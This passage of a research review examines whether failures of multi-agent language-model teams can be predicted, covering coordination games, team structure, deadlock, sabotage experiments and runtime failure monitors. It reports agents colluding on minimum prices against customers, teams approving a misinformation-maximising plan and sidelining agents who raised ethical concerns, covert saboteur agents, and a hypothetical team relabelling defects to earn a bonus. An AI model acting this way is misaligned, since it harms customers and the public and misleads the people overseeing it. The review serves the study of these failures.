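Many models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, which worked when it played with itself. In a game with GPT-5.2, Gemini recognised that the choice was arbitrary but chose "on" for cat, while GPT-5.2 decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Some models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it.

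GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy, although this should have made a shared convention easier to find. It did worse because it removed the wall in about 5% of games instead of 75% and turned the light on for both animals. Translating the rules into German or calling the signals "red" and "blue" also changed some models' choices, although the payoffs were the same. A forecast would have to account for the wording, as it would for payoff scaling in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

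More capable models did not consistently do better. The small Qwen3-14B played the safe strategy, but the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. These results give little support to the earlier expectation that miscoordination will fade as models improve, though it may be right in the long run.

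GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games. Giving both agents the same written principles for coordination led them to choose the wall consistently. For a team like this, a forecaster would learn more by checking whether the agents share a convention than by comparing their objectives.

### Teams that do not listen to their best member

Agents that can talk to each other may still fail to use what one of them knows. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave teams of four different models 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The agents discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

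| Benchmark | Team | Team told who the expert is | Best single model | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, meaning whichever member did best on each question, as in the last column. Nobody knows in advance which member that will be, and on multiple-choice questions it is sometimes a weak model that guessed correctly. Compared with the best single model overall, the teams scored 0.5 to 2 percentage points lower on four benchmarks and 10.5 points lower on MATH-500. An operator who replaced the team with that model would usually gain little accuracy but would not have to run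 the discussion.

The teams improved on four benchmarks when Pappu and colleagues told them which member had the most expertise on each question. This information did not help in another test, where the agents had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon and one agent had NASA's ranking and reasons. The teams' error was 79% higher than that of the expert working alone when they didn't know who the expert was, and 82% higher when they did.

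The transcripts suggest that this happened because agents without the expert's information often proposed a compromise between its ranking and their own, and the expert sometimes gave way. Teams that compromised more made larger errors, and larger teams did worse. The agents in this test ran on two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. But Anthropic found a related weakness in newer models when it divided the facts among four agents so that the facts all four had pointed to the wrong choice. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

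Compromise also protected teams from an agent with an opposed objective. Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result, but the team's performance barely changed. In these tests, a forecaster who looked only at objectives would have been wrong to expect failure from the team with a saboteur and success from the team with an expert, which wasted much of what the expert knew.

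### When every agent does the same thing

A team of identical agents can fail because its members think too much alike. In one of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them independently created a branch of the code called "mvp-game-loop". In another of the experiments, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems even though they could talk to each other.

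Such similarity is harmless when agents choose story titles but can be serious when they share a system. In one experiment, agents had to get their jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that contacted the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500. The agents' objectives conflicted mildly, since each was trying to get its own jobs accepted. But a forecaster couldn't predict from that conflict alone that they would all adopt the same aggressive solution at once.

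Similarity also makes extra reviewers less useful. If three reviewers each miss a certain defect 10% of the time, all three will miss it in one release in a thousand when their mistakes are independent, but in one in ten when they are copies that make the same mistakes. Pitre and colleagues found that debating teams built from a single model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more failures to recover from errors. A forecaster should therefore check how similar the agents' mistakes are, since measures of conflict will show only that their objectives agree.

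Agents that avoid disrupting one another may also be avoiding cooperation. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game for 12 hours. Agents running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes but added few of them to the shared code. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents added most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked together and also had a high rate of accepted changes. None of the groups produced a good game, so a forecast that the newer agents would merge their work could have been right even though the project failed.

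In another experiment, the agents cooperated when they were supposed to compete. Between three and eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same amount, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Standard theory predicts that sellers of an identical product who compete only once will undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents could communicate over a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched prices to the penny on a public board when they had no private channel. Matching prices can also result from competition, so the explicit agreements are better evidence of collusion.

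The sellers were not a team with a common goal, and a forecaster measuring conflict between their objectives would have classified them as rivals. Their cooperation succeeded from their own point of view. The failure was in the prices customers paid, and the forecaster would not have included customers' objectives in the comparison.

### A team in conflict with the people it affects

Teams that are meant to cooperate can also harm outsiders. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using 12 tasks in which business success could conflict with ethics. Ten were consulting projects based on real US enforcement cases. In one, agents had to suggest ways to increase a regional bank's profits, a goal that the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory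 lending. In the other two tasks, agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

A language model scored the consulting proposals for business value and for how well they followed the ethical principles that Anthropic uses in training. Shen and colleagues ran the finished software and measured outcomes such as the share of fake news it recommended or the share of sepsis cases it missed. The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's, for Claude Opus 4.1. Each score runs from 0 to 1.

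| Task | Business score | Ethics score |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 |

Single agents refused some of the consulting projects, and those refusals received perfect ethics scores, but this explained only about 22% of the difference between their scores and the teams' scores. People who rated 74 proposals without seeing the model's scores also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them 0.38 on average compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

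The teams often overlooked ethics when they divided up the work. Agents responsible for a narrow task, such as financial projections, tended not to consider wider consequences. Some agents raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored them and stopped emailing them. In one news project, an agent wrote a fairly balanced ranking method, then approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. An agent working alone had to consider the whole problem, and for the news task it usually added explicit safeguards that the teams left out.

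The ethics gap between teams and single agents depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in consulting (0.05) and sepsis treatment (0.01) but stayed at 0.14 in news recommendations. GPT-4.1 showed no similar gap, partly because its single agents already scored low on ethics. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that every team will behave worse than its members, or that a better-behaved model will always solve the problem.

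A measure of conflict between members cannot detect this kind of failure because it uses only the members' payoffs. If the software company replaced its two opposed scores with a shared bonus for releases with no recorded defects, the coder and the reviewer could earn it by fixing the defects or by relabeling them as planned improvements.

| | Coder | Reviewer | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the defects | 3 | 3 | 3 |
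| Relabel the defects | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The correlation between the coder's and the reviewer's payoffs is 1, so the team appears to have no conflict. This calculation doesn't include the customer's payoff, so the result would be the same if the customer's loss from relabelling were a hundred times larger. The correlation between either agent's payoff and the customer's is −1.

In a related test, Shen and colleagues told some agents in a consulting team to ignore ethics. The team's proposals became more ethical as the share of agents with this instruction fell. Members' objectives would match both in a team where everyone had the instruction and in one where nobody did. A measure of internal conflict would therefore give the two teams the same score, even though their proposals would probably differ.

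The forecaster can include the customer as a third party. On the misalignment score of Kierans and colleagues, the coder and the reviewer alone score 0. Adding the customer raises the score to 2/3, because two of the three pairs now have incompatible goals. But someone first has to identify who could be harmed and what they want, and the agents' instructions may not include this. For example, a sepsis patient has no agent on the team that is deciding how much to spend on treatment.

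## Can failures be predicted from who is in a team and how it is organised?

Some failures can be predicted from a team's members and structure. Before a run, an operator usually knows which models are in the team, who can message whom and who has the final say. Researchers have used such facts to predict which structure will score best on a familiar type of task, and when agents that share resources will interfere with each other. Predictions about how a structure affects a team's judgement have been less accurate. In one 2026 study, the structure that the researcher expected to be best for tasks with conflicting objectives scored worst with all four models.

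In most of these studies the agents share an objective, so the results show how much structure can predict without any conflict between members.

### Choosing a structure for a task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, built a statistical model that predicts success rates. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
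- **Led:** a lead agent divides up the work and checks the results.
- **Peer-to-peer:** the agents discuss the task and try to reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** a lead agent directs the others, who can also message one another.

They tested these structures with up to nine language models on six benchmarks, which gave 260 configurations. All the structures had the same tools, prompts and computing budget. The table gives average success rates.

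| Task | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (led) |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 34.7% (peer-to-peer) |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (peer-to-peer) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Software issues | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

Teams did well at financial analysis because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. The Minecraft tasks were hard to divide. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team that had a lead used separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, although looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

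The statistical model is a regression with 20 parameters. Its main terms are:

success rate = 0.43 + 0.13 × model ability + 0.17 × tools + 0.25 × single-agent success + 0.04 × agents − 0.24 × (single-agent success × agents) − 0.10 × (efficiency × tools) + 13 other terms

Each input is measured in standard deviations from its average, and the numbers of tools and agents mostly enter as logarithms. Efficiency is the success rate divided by the ratio of the team's turns to a single agent's. The other terms include the team's extra computation, its messages, duplicated work and the spread of errors.

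We can use the formula to estimate when extra agents stop helping. If we ignore a small term for duplicated work, the effect of adding agents is 0.04 − 0.24 × single-agent success. This becomes negative when single-agent success is more than about 0.17 standard deviations above average, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. The rule of using a team only if a single agent succeeds less than 45% of the time was right for 15 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations in the software and command-line tasks.

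But the exact threshold is doubtful. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.04 estimate runs from −0.07 to 0.16, and that uncertainty alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below average to 0.7 above. The evidence that single-agent success changes the value of extra agents also weakened when Kim and colleagues accounted for how similar results from the same benchmark are. In the office tasks, peer-to-peer teams did slightly better than single agents that already succeeded 63% of the time.

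### What the 87% measures

To test the model, Kim and colleagues repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the configurations and predicted the rest. It explained 37.3% of the variance in success rates. A simpler version, with only the language model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0%, so the other 16 parameters added little. Of the four versions they compared, the full model scored worst on AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters.

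The model did better at choosing between structures. It picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for models that used only the agents' ability and 20% for random choice. But the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the others, so a more demanding comparison would be with a list of the structure that had done best on each benchmark so far. Anyone with such a list could recommend a led team for the next financial task without a formula. When Kim and colleagues held out a whole benchmark, the model had difficulty predicting success rates.

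Some inputs are also unavailable before any agent has run. An operator has to try a single agent on the task to learn how often it succeeds. The figures for efficiency and messages came from the traces of all 260 configurations and are the same for every team with the same structure, so they can't show that a particular team communicates unusually badly.

Choosing the best structure is also a different problem from predicting how a team will fail. Peer-to-peer teams were the best choice for web browsing, yet they failed about 65% of the time, and the 87% figure does not measure how they failed. The study's classification of errors is closer to what such a prediction needs. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashing assignments, occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, 3.2% in peer-to-peer teams and 1.8% in led teams. These rates describe finished runs, but a forecaster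 could use them to predict the errors of new teams and then check the predictions.

### Structure or information?

In 2026, Ruicheng Ao, Siyang Gao and David Simchi-Levi raised a more general objection to comparisons between team structures. A team often has more tools, longer transcripts or more retrieved documents than the single agent it is compared with. If structure and information change together, we cannot tell which of them caused a difference in results. Suppose the software company replaces one reviewer with three, and each can search a different set of past bug reports. If the three catch more defects, it may be because of the extra reports, and one reviewer with access to all of them might do just as well. The clinic experiment had the reverse problem, since each agent in the team started with less information than the coordinator.

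Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, designed an experiment to meet this objection. Every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools, basic prompt and limit on response length, but they let the total amount of computing vary. A team that worked in stages used 3.6 times as many tokens per question as one whose members answered separately. They argue that the amount of computing a structure uses is part of the structure. An operator choosing between structures would probably agree, but a difference in accuracy could still come from the extra computing.

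### Splitting the Brier score

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's teams estimated the probability of real events, and the Brier score measured their accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. A 60% forecast of a late release scores 0.16 if the release is late and 0.36 if it is on time.

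The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. Calibration error is the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Discrimination measures how well the forecaster separates high-risk cases from low-risk ones.

In the software company's invented records, for example, 30 of the 100 releases failed. These were 24 of the 40 with conflicting objectives and 6 of the 60 with compatible ones.

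| Forecast | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every team | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 60% if objectives conflict, 10% if not | 0.21 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 90% if objectives conflict, 10% if not | 0.21 | 0.036 | 0.06 | 0.186 |

Raising the forecast from 60% to 90% makes it overconfident but does not change how well it separates the teams. An operator could fix the overconfidence by adjusting the numbers, but would need new information to improve the forecast of 30% for every team.

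### Five predictions written beforehand

Before running their experiment, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov wrote down how they expected each of five team structures to affect calibration error and discrimination. They kept the predictions in a public code repository but did not register them with a third party. The teams then answered 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, all settled after the model's training data ended. The agents could see past market prices but could not search the web.

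| Structure | Predicted calibration error; discrimination | Observed calibration error; discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers, averaged | Moderate; high | 0.020; 0.110 | 0.159 |
| Debate over two rounds | Falls over rounds; falls over rounds | 0.020; 0.100 | 0.170 |
| Planner with specialists | Low; moderate | 0.025; 0.112 | 0.162 |
| Research, analysis, then forecast | Both depend on the first stage | 0.013; 0.109 | 0.153 |
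| Discussion until agreement | Very low around the agreed value; very low | 0.026; 0.094 | 0.181 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov count three of the five predictions as successes: those for separate answers, debate (in part) and discussion until agreement. The planner was predicted to have a low calibration error, but its error was the second highest. They suspect that the planner was unsure how far to trust the specialists, and that this made its final probabilities worse.

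The other prediction they don't count as a full success concerned the team that worked in stages. This team had the lowest calibration error, which fits the prediction if the first stage worked well. But a high error would also have fitted, because a poor first stage could have explained it. To make this a real forecast, they would have had to measure the quality of the first stage separately.

Counting three of the five predictions as correct is also generous. The debate prediction was about changes from round to round, which the final scores cannot show. The agreement prediction was that calibration error would be very low relative to the value the agents converged on, but the error measured against what happened was the highest of the five. Only the prediction about separate answers held without much interpretation.

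The differences between structures were also too small to be reliable. Testing all ten pairs of structures requires a stricter threshold than usual, a p-value below 0.005, and the lowest p-value was 0.075. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that about 500 questions would be enough to distinguish discussion until agreement from the other four structures, and that most of the remaining comparisons would need up to 2,500.

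No structure beat the market price, which scored 0.152. The agents could see that price, so a program that repeated it would have matched the best team at almost no cost.

Individual questions do show the predicted failures. On whether the actress Renate Reinsve would get an Oscar nomination, four teams gave probabilities of 83% to 87%, while the agents that had to agree gave 35%. She was nominated. On a question about oil prices, the team that worked in stages gave 85% and the debating team gave 12%, and the event happened. These were among the three questions on which the teams disagreed most, so they show what can go wrong but are weaker evidence of how often it does.

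### Predicting the best structure for conflicting objectives

Tuan (2026), in *Dynamic Coordination Strategy Selection for Enterprise Multi-Agent Systems*, also recorded predictions in advance. The study covered 30 business tasks of five types, one of which required a trade-off between conflicting objectives. In one such task, a hospital's finance chief wants to cut spending on agency nurses by 20%, but clinical staff warn of more falls and readmissions. Tuan predicted that debate, in which agents take opposing positions and an arbiter decides, would work best. The alternatives were a single agent, consensus (choosing one of several proposals) and synthesis (combining them).

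A version of Claude Sonnet scored the answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for tasks with conflicting objectives.

| Model | Single agent | Consensus | Debate | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.858 | 0.881 |
| OpenAI | 0.934 | 0.946 | 0.925 | 0.941 |
| Qwen | 0.898 | 0.923 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Sonnet | 0.878 | 0.880 | 0.857 | 0.874 |

Debate came last with every model. Where it did noticeably worse than a single agent, the answers were usually coherent but lacked specific measures, such as a target staffing ratio.

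Across five types of task and four models, the predicted structure was the best in only 3 of 20 cases, while random choice would be right in about 5. Tuan acknowledges that the original prediction failed, but adds a more lenient test that counts a structure as "near-best" if it scores within 0.10 of the winner. All 20 predictions pass this test. But for tasks with conflicting objectives, the best and worst structures never differed by more than about 0.06, so any prediction would have passed.

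The differences are small enough that the choice of judge could matter. When GPT-5.1 rescored a third of the answers, its scores correlated only 0.40 with Sonnet's. After seeing the results, Tuan suggested using debate when a company must choose between incompatible options, and consensus or synthesis when it needs a balance. This is plausible, but it has to be tested on new tasks before it counts as a prediction.

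Here too, the conflict was within the task rather than between the agents' objectives. Every agent was trying to produce a good recommendation, so the study does not show which structure works best when one agent is rewarded for cutting costs and another for preventing falls.

### Deadlock over shared resources

Structure is a much better guide when the failure is deadlock. Suppose the coder and the reviewer each need both the test server and exclusive access to the code. If the coder takes the server while the reviewer takes the code, each waits for the other indefinitely. A rule that everyone must take the server first prevents this, because whoever gets it can then take the code. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1960s through the Dining Philosophers, who sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each philosopher needs two forks to eat, so nobody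 can eat if they all pick up the fork on their left.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave this problem to language-model agents in *DPBench*. When five agents acted at the same time without exchanging messages, they deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5, 70% with Grok 4.1, 77% with Llama 4 Maverick and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in 13% of runs. Random choices help because deadlock requires all the agents to do the same thing.

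They then changed the conditions for Gemini, the model that had deadlocked most often.

| Change | Deadlock |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Prompt without a stated goal | 100% |
| Prompt to consider what the others will do | 5% |
| Prompt to sometimes wait before taking a fork | 0% |
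| Prompt with a fixed rule for which fork to take first | 0% |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |

One round of messages made no detectable difference. The agents all announced their intentions at the same time, then had to act without a chance to respond to each other. With three rounds, they could change their plans after reading the others' messages. A forecaster who noted only that the agents could communicate would have missed the difference between one round and three. Giving the agents a memory of previous steps also had no detectable benefit.

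Someone could have predicted the fork rule's success before the experiment, using decades-old theory. The theory guarantees success only if every agent follows the rule, and these agents apparently did. The effect of group size is weaker evidence about language models, because deadlock among the random agents also fell as groups grew, from 13% to 0%. With more agents, it is less likely that every agent will be holding one fork and waiting for another at the same time.

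Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol determines the outcome, but the model still matters. When agents took turns instead of acting simultaneously, GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of runs, mainly because its agents kept waiting until time ran out. A forecaster who knew only the team's structure would not have expected this difference. The tests of messages and prompts used only Gemini, and most had 20 runs. With 20 runs, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

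The agents had the same goal of eating and the same set of forks in every version with five agents. A measure of conflict based on their objectives would therefore give the same score to a version that deadlocked in 0% of runs and one that deadlocked in 90%.

### Teams as distributed systems

A distributed system is a group of computers that work on a shared problem by exchanging messages. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that agent teams have the same basic properties. Each agent sees only part of the situation, several work at once, they coordinate through messages, and any of them can fail. If this is right, decades of theory about distributed systems should help predict how agent teams behave.

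One such forecast comes from Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a team can finish a fixed amount of work:

maximum speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel and s is the number of agents. If half the work has to be done in sequence, five agents can be at most 1.67 times as fast as one. A release that takes one agent ten days would then take five agents at least six days, so a forecaster could predict that the team will miss a four-day deadline without knowing its members' objectives.

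Mieczkowski and colleagues tested Amdahl's law on coding projects with 20 parts, using teams of up to five agents. Either 90%, 50% or 20% of each project could be done in parallel, which limits five agents to speedups of about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times. As predicted, teams gained most on the highly parallel projects and almost nothing on the highly sequential ones. But on the highly parallel projects, teams running on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell well short of the limit. Amdahl's law can therefore be used to rule out deadlines that a team can't meet, but the team may still miss deadlines that are possible in theory.

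The researchers also predicted how two kinds of team would fail. In one, they assigned the parts of the project in advance. In the other, the agents discussed and chose their own parts. Theory implied that members of self-organised teams would send more messages and interfere with each other's work, while teams with fixed assignments would suffer more when one member was slow.

| Median result | Fixed assignments | Self-organised |
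|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed software tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

All these predictions held. Agents in self-organised teams overwrote each other's files and started on parts before the code those parts depended on was ready. The theory therefore predicted recognisable kinds of failure as well as a lower score, but not how often each kind would happen. Some of the result follows from the design, since agents with separate assignments have little opportunity to edit the same file.

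Mieczkowski and colleagues call the teams with fixed assignments centralised, but no agent was in charge, because the experimenters had already divided up the work. The results therefore leave out the time a lead agent would spend planning and the damage it could do by planning badly.

### Teams with a weak or misaligned member

Composition can matter as much as structure, but its effects are hard to predict. In their web-browsing tests, Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models from the same company. Teams with a lead generally did better with strong workers under a weak lead than with weak workers under a strong lead. With Anthropic's models, a weak lead and strong workers beat a team of only strong models, by 42% to 32%. Yet in a set of 13 mixed teams, those with a lead scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of the stronger model. A forecaster could not rely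 on the members' average ability, because it also matters who does which job.

Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, studied teams in which one member had a different objective. Four agents had three minutes to cook and serve as many soups as possible in a version of the video game Overcooked. In most runs, one agent had hidden instructions to misbehave in one of three ways:

- A **reneger** agrees to do a job and then does something else.
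- A **misallocator** does useful work that belongs to its teammates.
- A **disruptor** leaves half-finished ingredients in inconvenient places.

The experiment had 720 episodes across three kitchens, four conditions (one with no misaligned member) and two sets of instructions for the other agents.

The researchers ranked the three types by how much information a teammate would have to compare to detect them. A teammate can catch a reneger by comparing one agent's words with its next action. Catching a misallocator requires comparing several agents' roles, and catching a disruptor requires following the team's progress over time. The ranking implies that teams should notice the reneger first and the disruptor last. The table gives the average step, out of 250, at which a teammate first mentioned the problem.

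| Model | Reneger | Misallocator | Disruptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51 | 47 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47 | 42 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68 | 73 | 112 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53 | 49 | 84 |
| Qwen3.5 | 58 | 55 | 92 |

All five models did detect the disruptor last, and it also did the most damage. With GPT-5.4 mini, teams served an average of 7.4 soups without a misaligned member and 4.7 with a disruptor. But four of the five models detected the misallocator before the reneger, the opposite of the order the theory implied. The gap in those four cases was only three to five steps, and another table in the paper gives 52 steps instead of 42 for GPT-5.4 mini's misallocator, which would restore the implied order for that model. The theory therefore identified the hardest member to detect but did not reliably rank the other two.

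The misaligned agent's job also affected how long it went unnoticed. In a small pilot, teams noticed it at around step 75 when it delivered ingredients, step 118 when it cooked and served, and step 138 when it moved ingredients to the pots. A forecast for a team with a misaligned agent would need to specify that agent's role.

Heo and colleagues found that teams recovered better when a single message both named the agent at fault and described the problem, perhaps because the others then knew what to change. Teammates named the disruptor in 97% of episodes, but did both in one message in only 31%. For the reneger, the figures were 90% and 61%.

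They also tried telling the agents to identify and correct any agent that was causing a problem. Teams with a disruptor went from 2.7 soups to 4.8, but teams with no misaligned member fell from 8.0 to 5.0 because agents interrupted each other over ordinary delays. On these figures, an operator who has to choose one set of instructions should use these only if the chance of a disruptor is above 59%, since they add 2.1 soups when there is one and lose 3.0 when there isn't. The gain may be smaller, because elsewhere the paper gives an average of 4.7 soups for disruptor teams with the ordinary instructions, which would leave almost no improvement.

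## How early can a failure be seen once a team is running?

Forecasts made before a run can use only the team's members, structure and objectives. Once the team is working, a runtime monitor can also use the first part of the trace to estimate whether the run will fail. In the software company, a monitor might raise Monday's 60% forecast to 80% on Tuesday because the coder and the reviewer have argued over the same line three times. Some monitors flag failures well before the end of a run. But a monitor can score well just by recognising difficult tasks. When researchers compare failed and successful runs of the same task, early predictions are barely better than chance.

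### Early errors and late symptoms

Many failures begin long before they show in the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a Claude model to read 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and find where each failure began. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its visible result was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it.

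A monitor would therefore often have something to find. But all 95 runs failed, and similar evidence may be common in successful runs too.

### AgentForesight

*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) trained a monitor to find the decisive error, which the paper defines as the earliest step whose correction would have let the team succeed. After each step, the monitor uses only the steps so far to decide whether to let the run continue or raise an alarm that names the step and the agent responsible.

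To train and test it, they built a collection of 2,272 runs called AFTraj-2K, in which small teams solve maths problems, write code or look up information. The 1,158 successful runs had to pass three checks: a correct final answer, no tool errors, and a language model's judgement that every step served the task. The 1,114 failed runs came from two sources:

- **Inserted errors.** The researchers took a successful run, put a mistake into one step (such as a calculation slip or a skipped check) and let the run continue. They kept it only if the team then failed, so they knew where the decisive error was.
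- **Natural failures.** Five calls to GPT-5.4 each suggested a decisive step, and three more calls checked every suggestion. The researchers accepted a step only if at least two of the three agreed that it was a real, substantial and decisive error, and the earliest one.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in two stages. The first stage used pairs of prefixes that differed by a single step, one ending just before the decisive error and the other just after it, and trained the model to raise an alarm only for the longer prefix. The second stage rewarded the model for raising alarms on the right runs, naming a step close to the decisive error and naming the right agent.

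The table shows the results on 332 runs that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Monitor | Failed runs with the exact step found | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 59.5% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without the training | 36.2% | 46.2% |

The biggest improvement is in false alarms. The paper's main score, on which AgentForesight gets 66.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 46.6, ignores them.

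AgentForesight did much better on maths (77.4) and coding (78.9) than on looking up information (48.7). All the failed coding runs and 333 of the 397 failed maths runs contained inserted errors, while most of the unsuccessful information runs failed naturally. Natural failures may therefore be harder to catch, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the monitor on Who&When, an outside collection of failed runs in which people had labelled the decisive step. AgentForesight found the exact step 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages seem to leave out runs in which a monitor raised no alarm, because 57.7% matches 15 of 26 runs and 38.1% matches 16 of 42. If those are the real counts, AgentForesight located about as many errors as GPT-4.1 but raised no alarm on more of the failed runs. Who&When has no successful runs, so it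 cannot test how well a monitor avoids false alarms, which was AgentForesight's main strength.

The labels in Who&When are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues examined 88 runs from this collection and placed the origin of the error before the labelled step in 37 of them. A monitor that raised an alarm at the origin would be scored lower for being early. They also found that 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the collection ended when a content filter stopped the lead agent and the surrounding software produced an answer no agent had written. A monitor would have little chance of predicting this from the agents' work.

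### Dream2Discern

In October, largely the same group published a second monitor in *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It was trained to predict whether a run will fail, but not to locate the error. After each step, it gives the run a risk score between 0 and 1.

Dream2Discern introduces a new way to train its monitor on a limited number of labelled runs. Old labels would often be wrong if researchers edited the runs to create more examples. When they changed one action in failed runs and let the teams continue, 86% of the verified results were successes. Dream2Discern therefore changes the monitor instead of the runs. In the "Dream" step, training slightly alters the monitor's internal weights in the direction that makes its predictions worse. In the "Discern" step, it teaches the monitor to predict the recorded outcomes correctly despite the alteration. The two steps alternate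 throughout training, and the finished monitor runs without the alteration.

The table gives results for the version built on Qwen3-8B. StepShield is a second collection, in which "failure" means an agent broke a policy.

| Monitor | AFTraj-2K: AUROC, accuracy | StepShield: AUROC, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dream2Discern | 0.96, 91% | 0.94, 88% |
| AgentForesight | 0.84, 77% | 0.83, 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71, 64% | 0.96, 87% |

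The comparison may be unfair to AgentForesight, whose original results imply an accuracy of nearly 90% on AFTraj-2K. The later test gave AgentForesight shorter extracts and did not count alarms at the last step. The Dream step contributed fairly little, raising AUROC by between 0.003 and 0.031 over the same training without it.

These AUROC figures use the highest score a run received at any step except the last, so they do not show how early the monitor detects a failure. A separate measure rewards early alarms. Counting missed failures as zero, that measure and the accuracy figures together imply that the alarm came with an average of 47% to 64% of a failed run remaining on AFTraj-2K, but only 11% to 36% on StepShield. The average AFTraj-2K run has about 12 steps, so even a good alarm may leave only six or seven steps to act.

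### How a predictor can score 0.90 without watching the run

AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one, even when the two attempted different tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, October 2026) shows what this comparison can hide.

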